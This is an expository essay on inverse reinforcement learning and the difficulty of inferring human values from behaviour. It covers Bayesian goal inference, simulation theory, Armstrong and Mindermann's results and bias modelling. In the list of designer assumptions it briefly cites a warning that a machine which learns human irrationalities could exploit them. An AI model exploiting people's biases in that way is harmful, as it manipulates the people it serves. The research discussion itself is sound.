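# Inferring human values from behaviour when the learner does not think like a human

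## The inference problem, and why people find it easier than machines

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what someone values from what they do. AI researchers study it because people struggle to write down what they want in a form a machine can follow, while their behaviour can be observed. The task is difficult because behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how well they turn wants into actions. Suppose a woman in a canteen passes the salad and picks the cake. She may like cake better, or she may prefer to eat salad, all things considered, but have picked the cake because it was at eye level when she was hungry. Her choice fits both explanations, but a machine ordering her lunch tomorrow should order cake if the first is right and salad if the second is.

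### Stating the problem

The learner is the machine, and the person is the human it watches. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. A policy specifies what the person does, or how likely each action is, in every situation. The planner is the process, including its errors, that turns a reward function into a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed actions, which requires some assumption about the planner.

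The learner usually infers the reward function with Bayes' rule. It starts with several hypotheses and a prior probability for each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis were true. The learner multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the behaviour. Calculating the likelihood requires some model of the planner. For example, the learner can't estimate how likely someone who prefers salad is to choose cake without assuming something about how that person makes choices.

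The most common view is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The person usually picks the better option, errors are random, and costly errors are rare:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and the value of a is the reward the person can expect from it. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best one.

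Suppose the learner weighs two hypotheses, that the woman values cake 2 units above salad and that she values salad 2 units above cake, and sets β at 1. She has talked about eating better, so the learner gives the salad hypothesis a prior probability of 90 per cent. One choice of cake has a likelihood of 0.88 under the cake hypothesis and 0.12 under the salad hypothesis, which raises the probability of the cake hypothesis from 10 per cent to about 45 per cent. A second choice of cake raises it to about 86 per cent. Allowing for noise in her choices is useful because a learner that assumed she planned perfectly would have ruled out the salad hypothesis after the first slice.

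Now let the learner watch 100 lunches, at 88 of which she picks the cake. Dividing the formula for cake by the formula for salad gives

β × (reward of cake − reward of salad) = ln(88/12) ≈ 2

The data determine only the product of β and the difference in value, not either factor separately. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, the formula gives 88 cakes in 100. It gives the same result with β = 0.5 and a difference of 4, which describe a sloppier chooser with a stronger preference. More lunches would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate the factors. This matters when the learner needs to know the size of the preference. Suppose fetching the cake has a drawback that the learner knows, from another source, to be worth 3 units. The learner should fetch the cake if the difference is 4 and leave it if the difference is 2.

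The cake at eye level creates a worse ambiguity, because it biases the woman towards cake every time, and noisy rationality cannot represent a consistent bias. Suppose she values salad 2 units above cake, but seeing the cake adds 4 units to its appeal when she chooses. With β = 1 she acts as if cake were 2 units better, and again picks it 88 times in 100. The same record could therefore come from either a woman who wants cake or a woman who wants salad. There is a general proof that behaviour underdetermines values.

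Richer observations help with part of this. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* that a choice shows the direction of a preference but little of its strength, whereas decision time varies with strength. People with a strong preference answer fast, and people who are nearly indifferent hesitate. Speed might therefore separate the sloppy chooser with a strong preference from the careful one with a weak preference. It would help less with the bias, since someone who grabs the cake on impulse is also fast.

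### How people read one another

People face this problem constantly and usually manage it. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* collects evidence that children recognise by around 18 months that others can have preferences unlike their own, and that preschoolers infer what someone likes when the person's choices differ from what random sampling would produce. Adults can infer a lot from a single action. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports a study in which online participants saw one decision by a player in a "Split or Steal" game show, where each player either cooperates or defects over a pot of money. When the player cooperated, participants inferred that the player cared less about the money and disliked coming out ahead of the other player. A model of the player's decision, run in reverse to infer motives from the choice,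 gave very similar answers.

People also infer what others want rather than simply copying what they do. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, participants learned from someone whose preferences among slot machines differed from their own. A model in which participants inferred that person's preferences predicted their choices better than a model in which they imitated, most clearly for the machine of middling appeal.

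Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued over two accounts of how people understand other minds. One is simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched in its modern form in separate 1986 articles. It holds that people use their own minds to simulate other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to guess an opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She needs no general knowledge of how minds work to do this.

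Supporters of the rival view, theory-theory, think that people do have such knowledge, mostly without being aware of it. This knowledge consists of rough laws, such as that people will, other things being equal, take an action if they believe it will bring about an outcome they want. Some theory-theorists think children learn these laws by testing hypotheses, as scientists do, while others think much of the theory is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two approaches to predicting how an aeroplane will behave either by calculating from aerodynamics or by building a model and running it. Someone simulating another person doesn't need to build a model, because their own mind serves as one.

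How well one mind can model another depends on how alike they are. Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that imagining being a suspension bridge in a high wind draws on what one knows of physics, so the "simulation" is itself theory, and he saw no reason why imagining another person should differ. Heal and Alvin Goldman agreed about the bridge, because simulating something radically unlike oneself requires a theory. But they argued that humans are alike in the relevant ways, so one person can run the same mental process as another and observe the result. Frank Jackson objected that this still relies on a piece of theory, namely that humans are psychologically similar. One reply is that the similarity has to hold, but the simulator need not know that it does.

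That seems a fair defence of simulation between humans, but it also gives a reason to doubt the method when a machine uses it. A learner that runs its own planner on a person's supposed goals will get the right answer only where its planner matches the person's, and nothing in the procedure will show where the two differ.

People also make mistakes when they simulate other people, despite being so alike. The best-known is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which adults read about Vicki, who left her violin in a blue container. Someone moved it while she was away. Some participants learned that it went to the red container, and others only that it went to "another" one. Vicki knows the same thing in both versions and should look in the blue container, but participants who knew about the red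 container thought it less likely that she would. The size of such effects in adults is open to doubt. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven experiments with large samples, which put one such effect at less than half its originally reported size.

Simulation theory easily explains such errors as failures by the observer to set her own knowledge aside before running the simulation. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) accepts this but argues that other errors do not fit. In one experiment, a child and an adult watch someone take a bead from a dish of red and green beads, keeping it hidden. Only the child knows that the bead is green. The child is then asked what colour the adult thinks it is. A child who simulated the adult well would answer that the adult doesn't know, and a child who projected her own knowledge would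 say green. Four-year-olds overwhelmingly say red. They seem to be applying a false theory, that someone who is ignorant must be wrong, rather than simulating the adult.

Adults also have false rules about how people think. They generally overestimate how logically others reason, which Saxe suggests is why the famous experiments on obedience and conformity still shock people. In some settings they make the opposite mistake and expect more bias than there is. When Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, the spouses took credit and blame about equally, though each had expected the other to claim the good events and disown the bad.

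*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* offers simulation theorists' replies to both the adult and the child cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most of the field has settled on some mixture of simulation and theory but does not agree on the proportions. Saxe's evidence matters whatever the right mixture is, because if people systematically overestimate how well others reason, a machine that learned to read people exactly as people do would make the same mistake.

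### Goal-reading as inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this everyday skill into mathematics. They assume that an observer expects others to plan more or less rationally, and that the observer reads goals by running this expectation backwards:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

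This uses Bayes' rule to infer a goal instead of a full reward function, and the likelihood comes from the noisy-rationality model, including its parameter β. Baker and colleagues treat "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as names for the same idea, and cite a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for the second name.

Their opening example is a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single goal, or have changed her mind, or have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, on the way to somewhere else. They turned each explanation into a model. The first allows a single fixed goal and noise, the second a change of goal, and the third a subgoal on the way. For comparison, they added a crude heuristic that uses only the latest step and picks the object it leads towards as the goal.

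Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a grid 17 squares wide towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. The models penalised each straight step by 1 unit and each diagonal step by √2, so a rational alien took the shortest path. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. In the first experiment, 16 people rated the goals while the alien was still moving. In the second, another 16 saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys and predicted the route from a new starting place. The correlations between the models and average human judgements were as follows.

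| Model of the alien's goals | Goal while moving | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fit is impressive, though the first column slightly overstates the evidence for inverse planning. The heuristic comes within 0.01 of the best model because an alien's latest step does point to its goal on most paths. The two differ on trials where the wall has a gap. When the alien walked round the wall although it could have cut through, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The heuristic misses this because it ignores routes the alien could have taken but didn't. The prediction task gives stronger evidence, because the model with subgoals performs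 far better there than all the others.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model did best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model has to count every detour as noise, which makes the alien look careless. By this measure, the same alien on the same path looks four times as reliable when the model allows its goal to change. As with the cake, how much error an observer finds depends on which purposes the observer considers.

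The experiments measured how closely a model agreed with human observers. They could not measure whether the observers were right, because the researchers drew the aliens' paths themselves and the aliens had no goals. The experiments also used simple mazes, where people may plan close to optimally, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but human action elsewhere is messier.

The equations do not settle the debate over simulation either, because an observer could invert a theory of planning or her own planning process, and Baker and colleagues say that their models suit both readings. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) argues that observers use their own planning process, and questions why a brain that already has a planner would store a separate theory of planning. On his account, the brain reuses its planner and by default does not adjust the inputs for the other person. A puddle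 in the path is treated as a fact for everyone, so "she stepped aside because there was a puddle" is enough explanation. The observer makes the effort to consider what the other person in particular believes only when this default fails.

### What the machine lacks

If Gordon is even roughly right, people find the inference easy because they start with most of what they need. The other person plans much as they do and usually lives in a similar world. Theory-theory leads to a similar conclusion, since a theory that evolved among humans, or that a child built up by watching them, is a theory of humans. A learner designed to plan well has neither advantage. It may plan further ahead than the person and represent the situation differently, and it lacks the built-in human sense of what counts as a mistake.

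Suppose a chess program watches a beginner take a pawn and lose her queen five moves later. The program's own planner would never choose that move in order to win, but would choose it in order to lose the queen, so the program could wrongly infer that she wanted to lose it. A human opponent would assume that she hadn't looked that far ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how people think about an unfamiliar game as "fast and flat", which is quite unlike how a strong chess program works. Lowering β doesn't correct for this difference well, because noisy rationality makes serious errors rare, whereas a person who looks two moves ahead will make a serious error quite reliably if its consequences come at move five.

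A learner can misread a person's goal if the two represent the environment differently, even when both plan equally well. The participants who reasoned about the gap in the wall saw the maze from above, and the models assumed that the alien knew the whole layout. Someone on foot might walk past the gap without noticing it. A learner with a map would then conclude that she was not heading for B, even though she was taking the only route there that she knew. This is another example of the curse of knowledge, and a machine with more sensors and a better map has more knowledge that it could wrongly assume the person shares.

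The learner also lacks a sense of what a mistake is, which is harder to make up for because more computing power or a better map would not supply it. A man spoons salt into his coffee, sips it and grimaces. Any human onlooker knows he meant to use sugar, but under noisy rationality by itself, his choice is evidence that he likes salt in coffee. The onlooker starts with a rough idea of what is good for people to want. Gordon quotes Saxe, his opponent in the older debate, as agreeing that people ordinarily explain actions by what is valuable or good, and turn to the individual's desires only as a correction. The grimace does not help a learner without that starting point, because it is just another action to explain until someone tells the learner what regret looks like.

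## What behaviour cannot settle and what the designer must assume

One might hope that a learner could find out what a grimace means by watching enough people for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that watching alone won't do it. They granted the learner far more than any real one could have. It knows what the person would do in every possible situation and how the world would respond, so nothing she does can teach it anything further. All that remains is to split her policy into what she wants and how she goes about getting it:

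policy = planner(reward function)

Every reward lies between −1 and 1. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce exactly her behaviour. A great many pairs are compatible, and they imply different things about what she wants.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy is enough to prove this. For example, a learner could hypothesise that a careful driver wants to crash. If it also assumes a planner that drives carefully whatever the driver wants, none of the driver's journeys will count against the hypothesis.

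In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a reward function is an average over all the planners the person might have:

P(policy | reward) = Σ P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner)

Behaviour cannot supply the last term, the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is. They call whatever fills the gap a normative assumption. It is an assumption about what the person values or what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply it.

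Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Econometricians infer preferences from sequences of choices much as IRL does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that both fields assume people maximise expected reward and still find several reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Part of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of her options unchanged. Another part goes away if the learner can watch a rational person in enough different environments. More observation does not remove the ambiguity about the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

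Regret is the value lost by following some policy instead of the best one for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the maximum possible. Suppose a learner must order either cake or salad for someone who values one at 1 and the other at −1. If it always orders cake and she prefers salad, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever she prefers. No other rule has a better worst-case guarantee, because a learner that orders cake with probability q has an average regret of 2q if she prefers salad and 2(1 − q) if she prefers cake, and one of those is always at least 1. The coin toss uses no observations, so even a complete record of her behaviour does not improve the guarantee.

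That is a harsh standard, because a worst-case guarantee has to hold under every hypothesis, including the one that the careful driver wants to die. A sensible learner would give such hypotheses little weight, but that leaves open where the weights should come from.

### Five explanations of one lunch

The woman in the canteen illustrates the competing explanations. She chooses between cake and salad in two situations, one with the cake at eye level and one with the salad there, and she always takes whichever is at eye level. Suppose that, unknown to the learner, she values salad at 0.5 and cake at −0.5, but being at eye level adds 1.5 to an item's appeal at the moment of choice. When the cake is at eye level, its appeal is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which is higher than the salad's 0.5, so she takes the cake. When the salad is at eye level, its appeal is 2 and the cake's is −0.5, so she takes the salad.

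| Explanation | Rewards with cake at eye level | Rewards with salad at eye level | How she chooses | What to order for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | cake −0.5, salad 0.5 | cake −0.5, salad 0.5 | Adds 1.5 to the item at eye level, takes the highest | Salad |
| The truth with signs flipped | cake 0.5, salad −0.5 | cake 0.5, salad −0.5 | Reverses the signs, adds 1.5 to the item at eye level, takes the highest | Cake |
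| Indifferent planner, zero reward | cake 0, salad 0 | cake 0, salad 0 | Takes the item at eye level whatever the rewards | Either |
| Greedy planner | cake 1, salad 0 | cake 0, salad 1 | Takes the highest | Whatever is at eye level |
| Anti-greedy planner | cake −1, salad 0 | cake 0, salad −1 | Takes the lowest | Whatever is not at eye level |

All five will always predict the same lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate, and the same method can construct them for any policy. The indifferent planner has the whole policy built into it, so the person need not want anything. The greedy planner takes the most rewarding action available, and its reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This works even in a long task that needs foresight, because each step of the person's plan earns a reward as she takes it. The anti-greedy planner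 takes the least rewarding action available, and its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's, so it produces the same behaviour.

One more experiment would not settle the matter. Even if the canteen hid the food and let the woman order by name, the greedy explanation could be made to fit any result by adding another entry to its reward function. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gives a richer example, in which someone bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules make it sensible to bid what she thinks the chocolate is worth. Before the auctioneer reveals whether it is milk or dark, he mentions a random number, and her bid moves towards it. This may be anchoring bias, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards itself, or she may enjoy naming numbers close to ones she has just heard. The auctioneer also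 calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour", and she bids more for the milk. She may prefer milk, she may prefer dark but let the nicer word sway her bid, or the nicer word may make the chocolate more enjoyable for her. The two explanations for the number and the three for the word can be combined in six ways, all consistent with the same bids.

Suppose the auctioneer now lets her choose the number. If she enjoys matching it, she should ask for a low one and save money. If she has the bias and knows it, she should ask for the price she already had in mind. If she does the latter, a defender of the enjoyment story can reply that she also enjoys stating her own valuation when someone asks for a number. Armstrong argues that this sounds contrived only because the reader already assumes that people want money and don't care about random numbers. Those assumptions are true of people,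 but the learner has to get them from somewhere.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually apply Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, makes this precise. A learner with a simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its program. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show why this fails for inferring values from behaviour, although it works well for many other kinds of inference.

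Write K for the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can get the policy by running the one on the other, which takes very little extra code. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it, again with very little code. So, for any compatible pair,

K(policy) ≤ K(compatible pair) + a little

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + a little

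Together these mean that the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant longer than the simplest compatible pair. Suppose a person's policy takes a million bits and each conversion takes 100. Then no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100. If the explanation that a sensible human would give takes 1,050,000 bits, it is at least 49,900 bits longer than the degenerate ones, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. More data cannot reduce this gap, because all the pairs predict the data perfectly.

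The flipped version of the truth is a separate problem. It differs from the truth by two minus signs, so its program is about the same length. A learner that ruled out all three degenerate pairs could still be nearly undecided between what the person wants and the exact opposite.

Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't help, since the indifferent planner is paired with the simplest possible reward function. Limiting only the complexity of the planner also fails, because the greedy planner is very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise slow programs, and find that the indifferent pair still does well because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy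 in the other half could still meet that requirement.

### What is proved and what is argued

The theorem that any reward function fits the behaviour is proved without conditions. The simplicity results are proved only for a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one that can express the conversions briefly. Some such condition is unavoidable, because one could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct explanation of human behaviour and every other explanation takes volumes to write. Ordinary languages seem to meet the condition. But even "a little" extra code can change the prior greatly. If the two minus signs add 20 bits, the prior could favour the truth over its opposite by about a million to one, or the opposite over the truth, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

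Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. This has to be a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "sensible", and a good definition would solve most of the problem. They offer three considerations in support. First, a full account of someone's biases must give their sizes and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Second, people's judgements about rationality depend on culture and circumstance. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which answer to a decision puzzle is rational after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to values without finding one.

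The argument is still incomplete, because the sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest program for the policy. Perhaps the shortest way to describe everything a person would do is to describe what she wants and how she thinks. In that case the degenerate pairs would contain the sensible one and be slightly longer than it. The reply is that the sensible pair carries information that the policy doesn't. It implies that the woman in the canteen loses 1 unit whenever the cake is at eye level and nothing when the salad is, and it gives similar figures for every other situation she could be in. The greedy and indifferent pairs put the loss at zero everywhere. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* sums up the case as the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. Refuting this would take a short program that computes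 the losses from behaviour, and nobody has one.

The argument that behaviour cannot settle a person's values does not imply that physics is hopeless too. A critic might say it does, since one could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists every event. But a physicist mostly wants to predict what will happen, including in experiments that nobody has run, and any theory that got all of those predictions right would do. The learner here can already predict everything the person would do, and it still has to work out what the person values.

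Some of the sharpest criticisms of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) came from its own referees, and appear on its review page at NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it. One referee complained that a paper about human irrationality contained no human data, and that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they may not recover the true reward. Another said that the regret theorem was Everitt's result in a new setting. This referee also objected that the draft assumed the sensible pair to be complex without arguing for it, and put no upper limit on the constant hidden in phrases like "a little". The number of pairs that count as among the simplest grows exponentially with that constant, so if it is large, being one of them means little. The referee found the explanation offered for the complexity assumption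 convincing and raised the score, but still saw little novelty in the regret theorem.

Rohin Shah raised a further doubt in his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, because the proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity and machine-learning engineers use different methods to favour simple models. He thought the result was suggestive for those methods too. That seems right, since there is no reason to expect any ordinary measure of simplicity to match human ideas of a mistake.

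### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines giving a learner unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thinks it is still far from solved.

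His argument depends on what the learner is for. A learner that only has to match an expert can copy her and needs no theory of her values. But people want machines that do better than they do, and such a machine must know which parts of a person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. A perfect model of the beginner who takes a pawn and loses her queen would take the pawn too. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this can't settle whether losing the queen was a mistake, because a model that treats the loss as a mistake and one that treats it as her aim make the same prediction. This is why Christiano describes the model of the person's errors as "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. He also doubts that a principled account of what the brain optimises would help, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which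 few people would want a machine to pursue on their behalf.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people behave almost rationally and simple noise describes their errors well enough. His example is driving from one place to another, which people broadly know how to do, and it has held up well. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its route recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Christiano contrasts driving with designing a city, running a company and setting policy, where the consequences are far-reaching and nobody is close to optimal. The referee who thought existing methods good enough was probably thinking of tasks like driving.

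### Looking inside the head

So far the learner has seen only behaviour, but it could also be allowed to look at the brain. Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. Black-box access lets the learner find out what the agent does in any situation, but not look inside it. White-box access reveals the whole mechanism, including which parts feed into which, but not what any part is for. Labelled white-box access adds correct labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

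White-box access to a person's reasoning, such as a complete brain scan, would help a learner infer their values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong and loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, matching his bet so that the cards decide. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. Her action is the same in both cases, but the programs that produce it differ. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Someone who could read the code could therefore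 tell which motive Alice had.

But they would know this only because the code includes names like "chance of winning". Without the names, the second program just calculates a number from Bob's behaviour and calls if the number is below half. She wants to lose if that number is her chance of winning, but wants the money if it is her chance of losing. The parts of a brain have no such labels, so a learner with a brain scan would have to guess what they represent.

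Simplicity doesn't identify the right labels for the parts of a mind any better than it identified the right planner. One could take a correct diagram of a mind and swap the labels on beliefs and preferences. One could also reduce both to wires and call everything else the action selector, which repeats the indifferent planner at the level of the mind's parts. There may not even be a part to label, since "preferences" might just be an observer's useful summary of the whole system, in the way that a team's style of play isn't located in any one player.

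Armstrong gives a still simpler case, in which the observer knows the entire program and it has almost no parts. A machine presses the left button. If someone flips a switch, it presses the right button instead, and if they flip it again, it goes back. Perhaps the machine likes pressing left and the switch coerces it. Perhaps it likes pressing right and the switch frees it from a constraint, or perhaps the switch changes what it likes. The code is consistent with all three readings. In a human, these would be the difference between brainwashing, liberation and a change of taste, which matters a great deal to a learner that can itself flip switches.

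The theorems concern behaviour, whereas the point about brain scans is an argument by example. With a good theory of the brain, we might find a structure that fits our idea of a preference so well that we would not be tempted to label it any other way. Even then, somebody would have to supply the idea of a preference to interpret the scan.

### The alien anthropologist

Armstrong imagines an alien studying humans, aAlice, to show how an intelligent observer with good data and good intentions could still misunderstand them. She notices that people say different things in public and in private, and when calm and when emotional. In her own species, sincere statements are the ones made in public under strong emotion, so she assumes the same of humans and treats what they say calmly in private as a social formality.

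She finds plenty of support for her theory. People write essays that call strong feelings authentic. They praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve the powerful, which seems to confirm the praise. She has contradictions to explain, but so would anyone who held the rival theory.

The obvious way to correct Alice is to explain her mistake calmly in private, but she believes people speak that way when they don't mean what they say. She may even agree politely, since she thinks a calm private agreement commits her to nothing. A passionate public argument would compete with everything else people shout, and it would sound odd because it was planned calmly in private. Alice therefore refines her theory to say that emotional public statements of calm private views are insincere. This refinement is true, and it makes her harder to correct.

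One reader of the story was surprised by aAlice's confidence and thought a good reasoner in her position would be too uncertain to act on her theory. This is a fair point, and a learner aware of its own ignorance would do less damage. But aAlice's theory may predict human behaviour very well, and if she judges theories by their predictions, she would see no reason to doubt it.

Another suggestion was to ignore what people say and instead trade with them or watch where they spend their energy, because choices that require giving something up reveal more than talk. Yet aAlice would see people pass up many profitable trades and might infer that they don't want to be rich. To avoid this mistake, she must work out which opportunities they noticed and which they could have followed through, and that requires a theory of how humans think. A third reader proposed an experiment: find a fact that people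 have a motive to lie about, and see whether they tell the truth about it in public or in private. This is the best of the suggestions, because some facts can be checked. The experiment would show when people are honest about those facts, but aAlice would still have to assume that they are honest about their values in the same circumstances. Even human readers disagreed about that, and one said that excitement sometimes lets people voice what they would otherwise hold back.

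Perhaps the designer needs only a few labelled examples. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this idea. In the optimistic version, people tell the learner a handful of things, for instance that anchoring in a particular experiment is a bias, or that people are at least weakly rational. The learner uses these to form roughly the right categories, and can then interpret psychology papers and novels, which were previously just more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic version, the categories are harder to separate. Anchoring, as in the chocolate auction, is formally very similar to a taste, and the brain seems to reuse the machinery of disgust for moral judgements about purity. The learner then sorts the examples correctly but makes mistakes on cases not far beyond them. The papers and novels don't help, because the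 learner lacks the categories it needs to read them properly.

The theorems show that the designer must assume something, but they don't imply that the number of assumptions must be large. A commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If we grant that this was what he wanted, we can rule out the anti-rational explanations. Armstrong agreed that a few such remarks eliminate the standard degenerate pairs, but expected many subtler wrong answers to remain, each simpler than the right one. The commenter thought that ordinary constraints, applied to enough data, might be sufficient. Neither offered a test. Humans do manage to infer one another's values with the assumptions they have, which is some reason for hope, though evolution may have supplied many of those assumptions.

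### Assumptions a designer can supply

Every working system makes assumptions of this kind, whether or not its designer has noticed. The main candidates are these.

- People choose what is best for them. The mathematics is then at its simplest, and in a task like choosing a route home the assumption is close to true. The price is that the learner counts every mistake as a wish.

- People are noisily rational. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much this buys when the person is still learning a task. If the learner assumes only that her losses from inexperience become negligible on average, it can identify her favourite action in each situation and nothing more about her preferences. If it assumes noisy rationality, there is a limit on how wrong its estimate of her rewards can be, which depends on how often she has visited each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational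 person would have to know the exact value of every option, which nobody does, and errors that lean the same way each time still pass for values.

- People have certain named biases. The learner can then subtract anchoring, say, or the pull of the shelf at eye level. It will misread any bias missing from the list, and it needs the size of each bias as well as the name. There is also a danger in success. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a machine that has learned people's irrationalities can exploit them.

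- People's goals are known in some tasks. If someone is trying to win at chess, her losing moves are mistakes, and the learner can study her planner directly. This gets round the theorem by supplying the reward function. It relies on her making the same sort of errors in tasks where her goals are unknown.

- What people approve of is a better guide than what they do. Sammy Martin suggested, in reply to Armstrong, that a learner could compare the two and treat the differences as signs of bias. People often discount the future less in what they endorse than in how they act, so there is something to find. But approval has biases of its own, any bias that affects both will go unnoticed, and aAlice shows what happens to an observer who trusts the wrong channel.

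- Preferences change slowly and beliefs change fast. This gives a learner with a brain scan, or a detailed model of one, some basis for deciding which part is which. It could go wrong over hunger, which changes what people want several times a day, and over a prejudice that someone has held since childhood.

- Psychology is roughly right about people. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* floats the idea of pointing the learner at a collection of research and telling it to take the contents as broadly true. One instruction would then bring in thousands of judgements about what is a bias. The learner must already understand the words in the way their authors did, and it would take on the field's errors, including effects that later turn out to be half the size.

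- Each person has a single, complete set of preferences. The learner can then rank any two options and never has to stop and ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people often have several competing standards and no settled way to trade one off against another. Someone who must choose between a job near her parents and a better job abroad will pick one if a questionnaire forces her to, and the learner will record a preference she may not have.

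## Building known biases into the model of the person

The easiest of these assumptions to put into practice is that people have certain named biases. The designer writes a bias into the planner as a formula, usually with one adjustable number for its strength, and the learner infers the bias and the reward function together:

P(reward, bias | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, bias) × P(reward) × P(bias)

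### A salad, a donut and a five-minute walk

Impatience is the standard example. The usual model is exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor γ for every unit of delay, so a reward t minutes away counts for γ^t of its full value. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value by a number that grows with the delay:

value = u / (1 + k × delay)

Here u is the reward's value when received immediately, and k measures the person's impatience. Suppose a woman has k = 1, with delays in minutes, and values a salad at 10 and a donut at 6. The salad bar is five minutes from her home, and she passes the donut shop after three. At home the donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the salad 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets out for the salad. At the donut shop the donut is worth 6 and the salad, still two minutes away, 10/3 = 3.33, so she buys the donut. Under exponential discounting she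 would not change her mind, because the salad is always two minutes further away than the donut, and her choice at both places would depend on whether 6 is more than 10γ².

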